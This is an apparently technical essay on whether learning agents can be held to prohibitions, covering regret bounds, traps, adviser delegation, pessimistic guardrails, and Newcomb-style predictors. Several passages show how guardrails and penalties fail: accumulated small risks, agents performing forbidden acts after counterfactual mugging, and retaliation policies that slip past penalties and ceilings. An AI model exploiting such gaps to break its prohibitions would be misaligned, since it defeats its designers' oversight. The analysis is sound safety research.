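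She tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never finish learning that the stove always burns. If its prior is rich enough, it always includes some way that a touch might help. Only a perfect model of the world would rule this out, and an agent with one would never be surprised by good luck. The conclusion is reasonable for stoves, but designers who have forbidden an agent to gas a town can't accept it, because they don't want the agent to keep testing whether gassing the town might help.

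Laws about average luck would repair the guarantee if anyone could write them. Suppose the agent also holds the laws described earlier, which cap the average loss from everything else at c, for c = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 3. If the true average is 1.57, the law with c = 1.6 is true and L* is 1.6. The guarantee then allows a touch in at most 0.03 / 2 of rounds, or 1.5%. Because the caps are 0.1 apart, this limit is never above 5%.

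Gelb's coin shows how much the guarantee weakens if each law averages over a fixed number of rounds, one of the two definitions that Matolcsi rejected. Let heads stand for bad luck that costs 3 and tails for good luck that costs nothing. However many rounds the average covers, some later run of heads is long enough to fill them all, which refutes every law with c below 3 and returns L* to 3. Bad luck makes up at most about two thirds of the rounds in the long run, so the guarantee allows the agent to touch the stove at least half the time.

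The other definition, which averages over the agent's whole life, fails because it makes the law depend on γ. Learnability describes how regret behaves under one fixed law as γ approaches 1, but a law that depends on γ changes as γ does.

A separate ceiling on the probability of a violation avoids this weakness, as it did in the flood example. A larger penalty also helps, but it reduces the allowed rate of violations only in proportion to its size. If the penalty for a burn is 300 instead of 2, the guarantee still allows a touch in up to 1% of rounds when everything else goes perfectly.

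### How fast regret shrinks

Learnability does not specify how long learning takes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved the first rates for a broad class of infra-bandits. It totals rewards over a fixed number of rounds N, so total regret here is N times the best worst-case reward per round, minus the agent's total expected reward when Murphy makes the choices that are worst for the agent.

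One of her examples is a small city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips are constant but unknown. How residents divide their trips between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights, in ways nobody can model. The city wants to keep waiting times low however people divide their trips, and it has to learn the two constants as it goes.

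The proof makes four assumptions:

- each action's credal set restricts only the expected outcome;
- the restrictions are linear equations, so a law can't state them as inequalities;
- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it;
- a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities specifies each law, and the equations depend on them linearly.

Under these assumptions, total regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner keeps a set of laws that are still credible and acts on the one with the highest worst-case reward. It repeats the best action under that law until the average outcome rules out a good part of the set. If the gap between the best action and the rest is clear enough, regret grows only logarithmically in N.

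The second assumption excludes the plant's original law, under which a skipped check causes venting with a probability of at most 0.002. If the agent observes only whether gas escaped, equations can fix that probability or leave it completely open, but they can't limit it to a range. The designers could avoid this problem by letting the agent see the valve's condition after each round. The law could then fix the chance of venting for a sound valve and for a worn one but leave open how often the valve is worn, so the overall chance would again lie in a range.

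Kosoy also showed that the assumption matters. In a family of problems that comes arbitrarily close to using inequalities, every learner's regret grows at least like N to the power (D − 3) / (D − 1), where D is essentially the number of unknown quantities. When D = 21, the power is 0.9. Over a million rounds, N to the power 0.9 is about 250,000, while √N is 1,000.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from bandits to a general setting in which the environment may react to everything that has happened so far. Their learner uses an estimator that works like a betting market. Each law is a bettor, and the market's odds are the estimator's current predictions. The bettors' total wealth is constant, but a bettor whose law is true would get richer whenever the odds strayed from that law, so the odds can't stray for long. The total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws, so doubling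 the number of laws adds very little error.

An estimator can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate reward. Suppose a true law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the action actually yields 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the law but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore added a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market predicts more reward than the agent gets.

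For bandits like Kosoy's, they kept the √N rate and reduced the dependence on the number of unknown quantities from quadratic to linear. They also covered robust decision processes, which have states, as the plant does, and run for T episodes of H steps each. With S states and A actions, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithms, whereas the best earlier bound grew like T to the power 2/3. For ten steps, five states, two actions and a million episodes, the new bound is roughly 158,000, or 0.16 per episode, in a setting where Murphy can hold the expected reward of an episode to 1. The guarantee can therefore be weak even for a tiny problem and many episodes.

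All these results compare the agent with the policy that has the best worst-case performance. Learning theorists often use a more demanding standard, the best fixed policy in hindsight. But Appel and Kosoy note that for some robust decision processes, regret against that policy grows exponentially with episode length.

In the newest result, from October 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner for a special linear case that achieves the √N rate and runs in a feasible amount of time. Showing feasible running time was not a goal of the earlier papers. (Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving the rate from N^(2/3).) The learner may never discover the full law. If the environment uses only some of the outcomes the law allows, the learner can't tell that the others are possible, but it doesn't need to, because they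 never affect its reward.

The difference between average and total regret matters a great deal for a prohibition, because at the √N rate the average regret per round goes to 0 while the total keeps growing. If each venting adds 1 to the loss, a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds allows 1,000 ventings, even when the rest of the world is as bad as the law allows. The proofs rely on this allowance because the agent learns by trying actions that may turn out badly. The theorems for laws with states also assume either that the agent can always return to an earlier state or that each episode starts afresh.

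## Prohibitions that must not be broken even once

Raising the penalty for venting doesn't reduce the number of ventings that a √N regret bound allows, which is 1,000 in a million rounds. The bound assumes that the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1. If a venting carries a loss of K, the designers have to divide all losses by K to apply the theorem, and in the original units the bound becomes K√N. Each venting adds K to the regret, so the bound still allows √N of them.

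Discounting further reduces how much a single violation adds to the agent's total loss. With γ = 0.999999, the agent's effective life is about a million rounds, and a loss of 1 in one round adds at most one millionth to the total. This contribution approaches zero as γ approaches 1. An agent that gasses the town once, or any fixed number of times, can therefore count as having learned its environment.

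Gassing a town does harm for longer than one round, so the designers could set the loss to 1 in every round after a venting. A venting at step n would then add as much as γⁿ to the total, which is close to 1 if it happens early. But this makes venting a **trap**, an action whose bad consequences cannot be undone, and the learning theorems assume that there are no traps. For any irreversible violation, the loss is negligible in the theory if it lasts for one round, and the theorems don't apply if it lasts forever.

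### Why no policy learns both heaven and hell

The example of heaven and hell shows why the theorems need this assumption. Suppose a policy goes left with probability p, and the first step itself costs nothing. Hell, with its loss of 1 at every later step, adds up to a total loss of

(1 − γ)(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = γ

The best policy for either environment loses nothing, so the regret is (1 − p)γ where left is correct and pγ where it is wrong. These add up to γ whatever p is, so at least one of them is γ/2 or more. A learner may use a different policy for each γ, but its larger regret is still at least γ/2. That bound approaches 1/2 instead of 0 as γ approaches 1, so no learner can learn both environments.

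Putting both environments into a single law hides the problem without solving it. If Murphy has to choose between them before the agent tosses a fair coin, the best worst-case loss is γ/2, and the coin toss achieves it. The agent then has no regret, but it still goes to hell half the time.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar pair of environments and concludes that the problem "clearly cannot be overcome without using prior knowledge about the environment". She also points out that algorithms with low regret on broad classes of environments tend to enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls traps "a big open question that seriously limits our mathematical formalism of real-world agency" and treats them as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism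 doesn't try to solve.

Some learning theorists avoid assuming that there are no traps by redefining regret to compare the agent with the best it could still do after its past mistakes. Under this definition, an agent in hell has no regret, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy's own answer, from a year before the first infra-Bayesian posts, was to let the agent ask for help. In each round the agent either acts or delegates to an adviser, who acts in its place. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each specifying how the world works and how the adviser behaves.

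The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state he must have at least a small probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. Where every action is safe, an adviser who picks actions at random meets both conditions, so an agent that always delegated to him would learn nothing useful.

The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis allows that the adviser might take that action in the current state. If even one rules this out, the agent delegates to the adviser. For example, suppose the adviser is a plant operator and the agent wants to open a relief valve at high pressure. If the operator would never do so under one remaining hypothesis, the agent leaves the decision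 to him and learns from what he does.

This works because the adviser never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real adviser might take, so it is safe. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability becomes very low, so there is a small chance that it drops the true one.

Kosoy proved that the agent's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the agent's effective life. Regret here is measured against a policy that avoids traps, so low regret limits the chance of an irreversible violation. For example, if a trap adds 0.5 to the loss of every later round, an agent with a regret of 0.01 has at most about a 5% chance of entering it during its effective life.

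Reaching a regret of 0.01 may take a very long time, though, because the bound also contains a factor of N^1.5. With ten hypotheses and an effective life of a million rounds, the two factors multiply to 1, the highest regret possible, and the bound contains other factors as well.

The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the list must include the true environment together with the adviser's true policy. It doesn't cover an operator who occasionally opens the wrong valve, because his mistakes violate the assumption that makes the check safe.

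### Pessimism about events without precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines an adviser with worst-case reasoning. The agent has a list of world-models with Bayesian weights. At each step it takes the most probable models, adding them in order until they hold a fraction β of the total weight, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. It always defers to the adviser when that policy's worst-case reward is zero. Otherwise it defers at random, and more often when the adviser seems likely to do much better than the worst case.

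Consider something that has never happened, such as opening a particular valve at high pressure. For every such event (within limits on how hard it is to recognize), the list contains an alarmist model. This model matches the true environment until the event happens, and from then on it gives zero reward forever. Until then the two models predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour the true model over the alarmist one. While the alarmist model is in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter's bound then comes to

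probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − β) / w

where w is the prior weight of the alarmist model. If w is 0.001, the designers need β = 0.99999 to bring the probability down to 1%. They could raise w by having the agent watch the adviser for a long time first, which removes weight from models that predict badly.

This limits the chance of even one violation over the agent's whole life, which a regret bound doesn't do. The designers don't need to describe the violation or even foresee it. But the agent also avoids harmless novelties, because each of them has an alarmist model too. It can take up a new practice only after the adviser has tried it, and once the adviser has caused an event, the theorem no longer protects against it. The designers therefore have to trust the adviser never to cause the catastrophe.

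The theorem applies to events that are determined by the history and the agent's latest action, and the escape of gas after a routine action isn't determined by these. If the action has a 1% chance of letting gas escape, the alarmist model lowers the action's value by only about 1%, so the agent may still take it. To rule out such actions, the event has to be defined as "taking an action with more than a certain risk of an escape", and a program within the limits must be able to recognize these actions.

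The agent updates each model separately and selects a new set of models at every step, so it may abandon its plans, like the agent in the urn example. The bound still holds because it only requires the alarmist model to be in the set at each step.

Cohen and Hutter also showed that the agent eventually does at least as well as the adviser, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. They couldn't say how fast, and they note that traps make general regret bounds impossible. Like Kosoy, they assume the true environment is on the list, because the alarmist model is a copy of it. They suggest a list that includes every computable environment, which makes the assumption harmless but leaves no practical way to calculate the weights.

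### A guardrail outside the agent

The pessimism can also be built into a guardrail separate from the agent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed one that rejects an action when a plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

The guardrail has its own list of theories with Bayesian weights. It ranks them by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives. If the third theory gives a 30% chance of venting and the others give none, the guardrail uses 30%, whereas the weighted average would be 2.4%.

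The theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the chance the guardrail calculates, at any step or for any action. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and the designers want δ = 0.05, they need an α below 0.0005. The proof works because the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to drop far below its starting value.

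Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed bandit that explodes and ends the episode if a reward is too high. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so the theorem is uninformative unless α is below about 0.001. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. The agent died often when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values of α, the results were about the same as with a guardrail that averaged the theories.

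The guardrail also checks one action at a time, so many small risks can again accumulate. In the experiment, an episode had up to 25 steps. If the limit is a 10% chance of harm per action, 25 actions at that limit give a 93% chance of an explosion. So even a guardrail using the true probabilities allowed many deaths at this limit.

If the true theory isn't on the list, the bound may fail. With independent data from a fixed source, the weights still concentrate on the theories that predict the data best, but those theories can be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and hope for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data.

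A law is a partial explanation of this kind, and its upper probability of violation could be the guardrail's figure. But the proof doesn't directly apply to laws. The probabilities that an ordinary theory gives to the possible next observations add up to 1, so no rival theory can be expected to gain credit relative to the true one. The upper probabilities under a law can add up to more than 1. If the guardrail gave laws credit according to the upper probability of what it observed, a law that allows everything would always get full credit. Its upper probability of harm is 1, so a guardrail that kept this law would reject every action, much as happened with the loosest law when each law had its own ceiling. Bengio and colleagues' problem would therefore remain open even for a guardrail that used laws, unless somebody found a better way to decide which laws to keep.

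### Learning without a model of the world

Later work drops hypotheses about the environment altogether. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that never observes how risky its actions are, but can ask an adviser what he would do and can measure how similar two situations are. They want the agent's total chance of catastrophe over T rounds, not just its average per round, to approach the adviser's as T grows. They assume that what the adviser would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the difference in risk at most a constant L times the distance between the situations.

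Having an adviser to ask isn't enough by itself. A proof shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in an ever smaller share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the adviser would certainly avoid one. The agent also needs to know a class of policies that contains the adviser's policy and is simple enough to learn. Given such a class, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the adviser goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

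*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with traps. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the adviser's choices. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for a past situation within distance r in which the adviser took the predicted action, and it asks the adviser if it finds none. Each wrong prediction it follows therefore adds at most L × r to the risk.

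Suppose a single number describes each situation and the agent acts for a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, r is 0.001 and the agent makes about 32 wrong predictions, so the added risk is about 0.03 × L. The agent asks for help about 32,000 times. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, the agent asks about 530,000 times and the limit on the added risk is 0.53 × L, which is too high to guarantee much. Both figures rise so steeply because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions.

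These theorems don't require realizability in the sense used so far, because the agent has no list of environments. But they still require a form of it for the adviser's policy, which must belong to a class the agent knows. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody knows how to build such a detector. Plaut and colleagues also measure the agent's risk against the adviser's, so an agent with a careless adviser may be careless too.

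Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the adviser as well. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round it either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount, although similar situations give similar rewards.

The agent therefore needs some caution. If it follows the policy in the first round however unfamiliar the situation is, its expected regret can be infinite when extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can't help if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent has no safe place to start learning. Liaw and Plaut's agent follows the policy only within a certain distance of familiar situations, and only where its experience hasn't already shown the policy to be harmful. Its average regret goes to zero if the situations are drawn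 independently from a fixed distribution.

This is again a regret bound, so it allows some harm while the agent is learning. It also assumes that abstaining is always safe, but doing nothing can violate a prohibition, for example at a plant where a tank bursts unless someone opens the relief valve.

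## Prohibitions when the environment predicts the agent

The plant in the earlier examples reacts only to what the agent does. People, companies and AI systems may also predict what the agent will do and act on those predictions before it has done anything. What the agent would do in some situation can then matter even if that situation never arises, but a prohibition on events doesn't cover acts that never happen.

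### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega, the predictor from the earlier betting game, has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. We assume for now that Omega is never wrong.

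Agents that one-box leave with $1 million, and agents that two-box leave with $1,000. Two-boxing can still look right because it yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds.

An infra-Bayesian agent can't simulate Omega, so it assumes Murphy chooses Omega's prediction. Let the loss be the amount, in thousands of dollars, by which the payout falls short of $1,001,000, the largest conceivable payout.

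| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Two-box | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent two-boxes on these figures. The mistake is to let Murphy combine a policy with a false prediction, which Omega never makes. Kosoy and Appel's remedy is the **Nirvana trick**, which assigns the best possible outcome to any history in which the agent's action contradicts the prediction. The 1,001 in the table becomes 0, so Murphy avoids every prediction that the agent would contradict. The worst-case loss is then 1 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

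The agent never expects to receive this reward. The trick only removes impossible histories from Murphy's options, and it relies on Murphy choosing the worst remaining one. An agent that planned for the best case would instead need an enormous loss for every contradiction.

In the first version of the trick, the reward for a contradiction was infinite, so Murphy avoided even the smallest chance of one. But infinite values cause problems elsewhere, such as in the update rule, which needs the losses it carries over from other branches to be finite. Giving contradictions the lowest ordinary loss avoids these problems, but then a contradiction that is very unlikely or far in the future may not deter Murphy from a false prediction.

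### Deleting the impossible histories

Gelb's December 2025 article on Newcombian problems gets the same result by deleting probability mass. It uses **contributions**, which are distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than one, and the missing probability counts as zero loss. A **fuzzy law** maps each policy to a set of contributions. It is called fuzzy because a distribution P can belong to such a set to a degree. If the set contains 0.4 times P but no larger multiple, P belongs to it to degree 0.4.

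Gelb turns a problem with a perfect predictor into a fuzzy law as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, Murphy picks any policy as the prediction, and the agent doesn't see which.
2. As long as the agent acts as predicted, it receives observations with the probabilities that the problem specifies for the predicted policy.
3. If the agent does anything else, the whole probability of that history disappears.
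4. When the episode ends, Murphy picks a new prediction.

In Newcomb's problem, if Murphy predicts that a one-boxing agent will two-box, no probability is left, which counts as a loss of 0. The correct prediction gives a loss of 1, so Murphy predicts correctly. If the agent has this law on its list and faces the problem repeatedly, it can have low regret only by learning to one-box.

The method doesn't work for an agent that can toss its own coin. Suppose the agent chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing by tossing a fair coin in each episode. Whatever Murphy predicts, half of the remaining probability disappears each time, leaving 1/1,024 after ten episodes. Even if Murphy predicted two-boxing throughout, the average loss would be 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98, which is better than the one-boxer's 1. The agent would score well only by being unpredictable, in a problem where Omega always predicts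 it. Kosoy and Appel therefore consider only deterministic policies, as does Gelb. An agent that needs a random number has to get it from a device in the environment, and the law determines how far to trust that device.

Aryal and colleagues allowed their agents to randomize, but their predictor could read the agent's probability of one-boxing. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing, and the predictor's accuracy a ranged from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Switching from two-boxing to one-boxing gives up $1 but raises the chance of a full box by 2a − 1, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 10 × (2a − 1) > 1, or a > 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on both sides of that threshold. However, the experimenters had told it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test checked how it chooses between policies, not whether it can discover that something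 is predicting it.

Many ordinary reinforcement learners would get this problem wrong even with plenty of experience. Aryal and colleagues cite a proof that a learner which estimates the value of each action can settle on a policy only if that policy's actions are the best ones while the policy is in place. One-boxing fails this condition. If a learner one-boxes almost every time and the predictor knows this, the predictor nearly always fills the opaque box. The learner then gets an extra $1 whenever it experiments with taking both boxes, so it drifts away from one-boxing.

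### Acting for the sake of another branch

Infra-Bayesianism and evidential decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reader of one introduction to infra-Bayesianism suspected that the two theories were the same. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that gave false predictions zero probability would also one-box under evidential decision theory, because that theory recommends the act that would be the best news.

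A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An evidential agent that sees heads knows that it can no longer win the $10,000, so it keeps its money. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its update rule still counts the branch that didn't happen.

If loss is the shortfall from $10,000, an agent that pays loses $10,100 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses loses $10,000 either way. Murphy could falsely predict that the paying agent will refuse. The agent would then lose $10,000 on tails, but its payment on heads would contradict the prediction and remove that half of the probability from the total. The expected loss would be $5,000, slightly less than the $5,050 Murphy gets by predicting correctly.

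The infra-Bayesian agent also refuses a kind of blackmail that works on an evidential agent. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, paying would mean there are no termites, so the evidential agent pays. But a policy of paying leaves the chance of termites at 1% and adds a 99% chance of losing $1,000 to the blackmailer, which raises the expected loss from $10,000 to $10,990. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses because it compares whole policies.

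Comparing whole policies has a worse result when the mugger wants a forbidden act instead of $100. If the designers penalize the act by K dollars, the agent will agree to perform it on heads whenever K is below 10,000. When the coin lands heads, the agent then does something forbidden and gains nothing in that branch. This resembles the case of the agent that ignored the alarm at the plant, except that here a penalty allows the violation and a ceiling of less than 1/2 on its probability would prevent it.

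### False predictions that the agent can't expose

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type. An exception arises when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Omega now fills the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take only that box. A policy has to specify what the agent does on seeing the large box full and on seeing it empty. The table gives the losses, again in thousands of dollars, for two policies that take both boxes when the large one is empty.

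| What the agent does if the large box is full | Murphy predicts it would take one | Murphy predicts it would take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Takes both | 0 (contradiction) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In reality the first policy earns $1 million and the second earns $1,000, but the agent is indifferent between them because of the 1,000 in the first row. That value arises when Murphy falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes, which leaves the large box empty. The agent could refute this prediction only by seeing the large box full and leaving the small one. Because the prediction ensures that the agent never sees a full box, no contradiction occurs and no probability disappears.

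Gelb's condition for excluding such cases is **pseudocausality**. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal. In transparent Newcomb, always taking both boxes produces only one history, in which the box is empty and the agent takes both. This history is consistent with the first policy in the table, which is optimal and also takes both boxes on seeing an empty box, yet always taking both boxes is far worse. Similarly, there is a worse policy that produces only histories consistent with the other optimal policy, which always takes one box, so the problem isn't pseudocausal.

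A small error rate restores the condition. Suppose Omega fills the box 1% of the time even when it predicts that the agent would take both. If Murphy makes the false prediction, the agent has a 1% chance of seeing a full box, taking only that one and contradicting him. This isn't enough in a single episode, where both policies have a worst-case loss of 990. But a contradiction erases the entire history, including losses from earlier episodes, so the effect accumulates. After m false predictions, only 0.99^m of the probability is left. Over 1,000 episodes, Murphy does best by making about 100 false predictions, which gives the first policy an average loss of about 37 per episode, compared with 990 for the second.

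This takes longer when the error rate is smaller. With an error rate of one in a million, Murphy could repeat the false prediction a million times and still have 37% of the probability left.

Gelb proved a general theorem about repeated problems of this kind, in which every episode has the same fixed length and the predictor treats each episode separately. If the problem is pseudocausal, then as the discount factor γ approaches 1:

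- the lowest worst-case loss under the fuzzy law approaches the lowest loss achievable in the real problem;
- any family of policies that becomes optimal for the law also becomes optimal for the real problem.

The proof generalizes the calculation above. If the agent follows a suitable optimal policy, every false prediction that would push its loss above the optimum also removes at least a fixed share of the probability. Murphy therefore can't gain from such predictions in the limit, because a few of them affect a negligible part of a long life, and many of them leave almost no probability for the losses to count.

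The exception may not be serious, because every decision theory needs a fairness condition (one can always invent a scenario that punishes whoever follows the theory) and real predictors make mistakes. Kosoy and Appel also described ways to handle a perfect predictor, such as making the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intends, or treating contradictions as possible with an infinitely small probability. One commenter still took the exception as a sign that the theory is about which actions look good across a distribution, rather than which facts about the agent's program make it succeed. Kosoy partly agreed, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn.

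The exception does matter for prohibitions that rely on outside enforcement. Suppose an inspector lets the plant run only if she predicts that the agent won't vent gas while it is running. The loss is 10 a day if the plant is closed, 1 if it runs without venting, and 0 if it runs with venting. If the inspector is never wrong, a venting policy keeps the plant closed and loses 10 a day, while a clean policy loses 1. But Murphy can make her predict venting under either policy, and a clean agent can't show that the prediction is false while the plant is closed. Both policies therefore have a worst-case loss of 10 a day. Raising the penalty for venting doesn't help, because no gas is vented while the plant is closed.

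An inspector who sometimes mistakenly lets a venting agent operate would restore the incentive over many days, as long as the law rules out an error rate of zero. If the law allowed any rate from 0 to 1%, Murphy could choose 0 whenever the agent was clean, and the clean policy would score 10 again. The agent would then prefer the clean policy only if the penalty for venting were above 10.

### A threat that the agent never carries out

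The roles can also be reversed, with the agent deterring a rival. Suppose the rival can attack the agent, and an attack causes the agent a loss of 10. The rival predicts the agent's policy and attacks unless it expects the agent to retaliate. The designers have forbidden retaliation and attached a penalty K to it. The rival's predictions are wrong 1% of the time, and retaliation has no other effect on the agent's loss.

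A retaliating agent suffers an attack only when the rival makes a mistake, and it then incurs the penalty as well. An agent that never retaliates suffers an attack 99% of the time. Murphy gains nothing from false predictions here, so the expected losses are

retaliating policy: 0.01 × (10 + K) = 0.1 + 0.01K

yielding policy: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

The agent adopts the retaliating policy unless the penalty K is above 980, which is 98 times the loss from the attack. A penalty that looks severe may therefore be far too small. In general, if the rival errs with probability e, the penalty has to exceed 10 × (1 − 2e) / e.

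| Rival's error rate | Penalty needed to deter the agent | Upper probability of retaliation per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 980 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 9,980 | 0.001 |
| 0 | no finite penalty is enough | 0 |

The better the rival predicts, the less the prohibition restrains the agent. Against a perfect predictor the retaliating agent never suffers an attack and never retaliates, so it never pays the penalty, however large. A ceiling on the probability of a violation has no effect either. The upper probability of retaliation is 0, which satisfies every ceiling. (With an error rate of 1%, a ceiling of 0.1 on ever retaliating would exclude the policy if the agent expected more than ten rounds.)

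The yielding policy produces a history that a retaliating agent could never produce, in which the rival attacks and the agent does nothing. The problem is therefore pseudocausal, so the preceding result doesn't come from the gap in the theory that transparent Newcomb exposed. If Murphy falsely predicts that a retaliating agent will yield, the rival attacks, the agent retaliates and the probability disappears. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore reliably work out that it benefits from threatening a perfect predictor, but it may see no benefit in reassuring a perfect inspector.

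A prohibition on events thus doesn't forbid dispositions. Some designers may accept this because a threat that is never carried out kills nobody, but they would be relying on the agent's law to describe the rival correctly. If the rival makes mistakes, or attacks without predicting anything, an agent that keeps to its policy will retaliate every time. The penalty and the ceiling did not affect that part of the policy, because under the law it had no chance of being used.

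The designers can reduce this risk by adding a second law, under which the attack happens regardless of the agent's policy. If that law has weight 0.01 and the perfect predictor has weight 0.99, the retaliating policy scores 0.01 × (10 + K) and the yielding policy scores 10, so a penalty K above 990 is enough. Separate ceilings for each law work better, because any ceiling below 1 on the second law excludes the retaliating policy. Both methods require the designers to have thought of the unprovoked attack beforehand.

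A rule on policies would not depend on this, because it would reject any policy that prescribes retaliation after any history, even a history that every law rules out. The designers could check it by inspecting the policy, without knowing how well the rival predicts. When the rule prohibits a single kind of act, it is equivalent to removing that act from the agent's available actions, because a policy can't prescribe an action the agent doesn't have.

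Such a rule is harder to write for an outcome like venting, which may or may not follow from a given action. The designers would have to limit the chance of venting after every history, but a fuzzy law doesn't define that chance for a history whose probability has disappeared, so they would need a separate model of what happens in situations that are impossible under the agent's own laws.

The rule also makes the agent easier to exploit. With an error rate of 1%, the rival attacks the yielding agent in 99 rounds out of 100, and the agent loses an average of 9.9 per round. A retaliating agent would lose 0.1, excluding the penalty. If retaliation would be a catastrophe and the 1% is only a guess, the extra loss of 9.8 per round may well be worth accepting, because the other agent would retaliate after a single mistaken attack.

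## Prohibitions on which computations are run

A ban on venting gas or on retaliating refers to states and actions in the agent's model of the world, and the agent may replace that model. Suppose the plant's designers wrote their prohibition for a model with the states "sealed" and "vented", but the agent later switches to a theory of particles and fields that predicts the gauge readings better. The new theory has no state called "vented", so someone must decide which arrangements of particles count as vented. If the agent decides, the prohibition depends on how well the agent translates "vented" into the new theory.

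In 2021, Kosoy and Appel published **infra-Bayesian physicalism**, a version of their theory that avoids this translation. The agent is part of the universe it reasons about, and its loss depends only on which computations the universe runs and on their results. Computations are the same under any physics, so a prohibition on running one keeps its meaning when the agent changes its beliefs about physics. But the 2021 version made every such prohibition useless. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) repairs it using mathematics that he credits to Kosoy.

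### An agent inside the universe

The agents described so far exchange actions and observations with an environment across a fixed boundary. Kosoy calls such agents Cartesian. A Cartesian hypothesis has to predict observations, so in addition to the laws of physics, the agent needs bridge rules that translate particles and fields into, say, the pixels of its camera.

These rules are complicated, and Kosoy told Filan that they have an odd effect on an agent that prefers simple hypotheses. If someone throws a towel over the camera, the event is complicated in terms of physics and has no special importance. But to the agent, "all pixels are black" is a simple event, so it gives real weight to the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever this happens. The plant's agent might take seriously the hypothesis that gas is harmless while the camera is covered.

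A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole universe from no particular position, and the agent looks for its own program inside it. To find out whether the hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares two cases: one in which its program, given a red room as input, outputs "raise the left hand", and one in which it outputs "raise the right hand". If the universe would look different in the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, so the agent sees a red room.

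The same test works for any computation. The universe runs a computation if the physical world would be different had the computation's result been different. The test applies whether or not the agent can observe the computation, and whether it takes place in a brain, on a distant server or in the agent's own reasoning. A ban on a certain kind of suffering would therefore cover people the agent never sees, as well as people it simulates while thinking.

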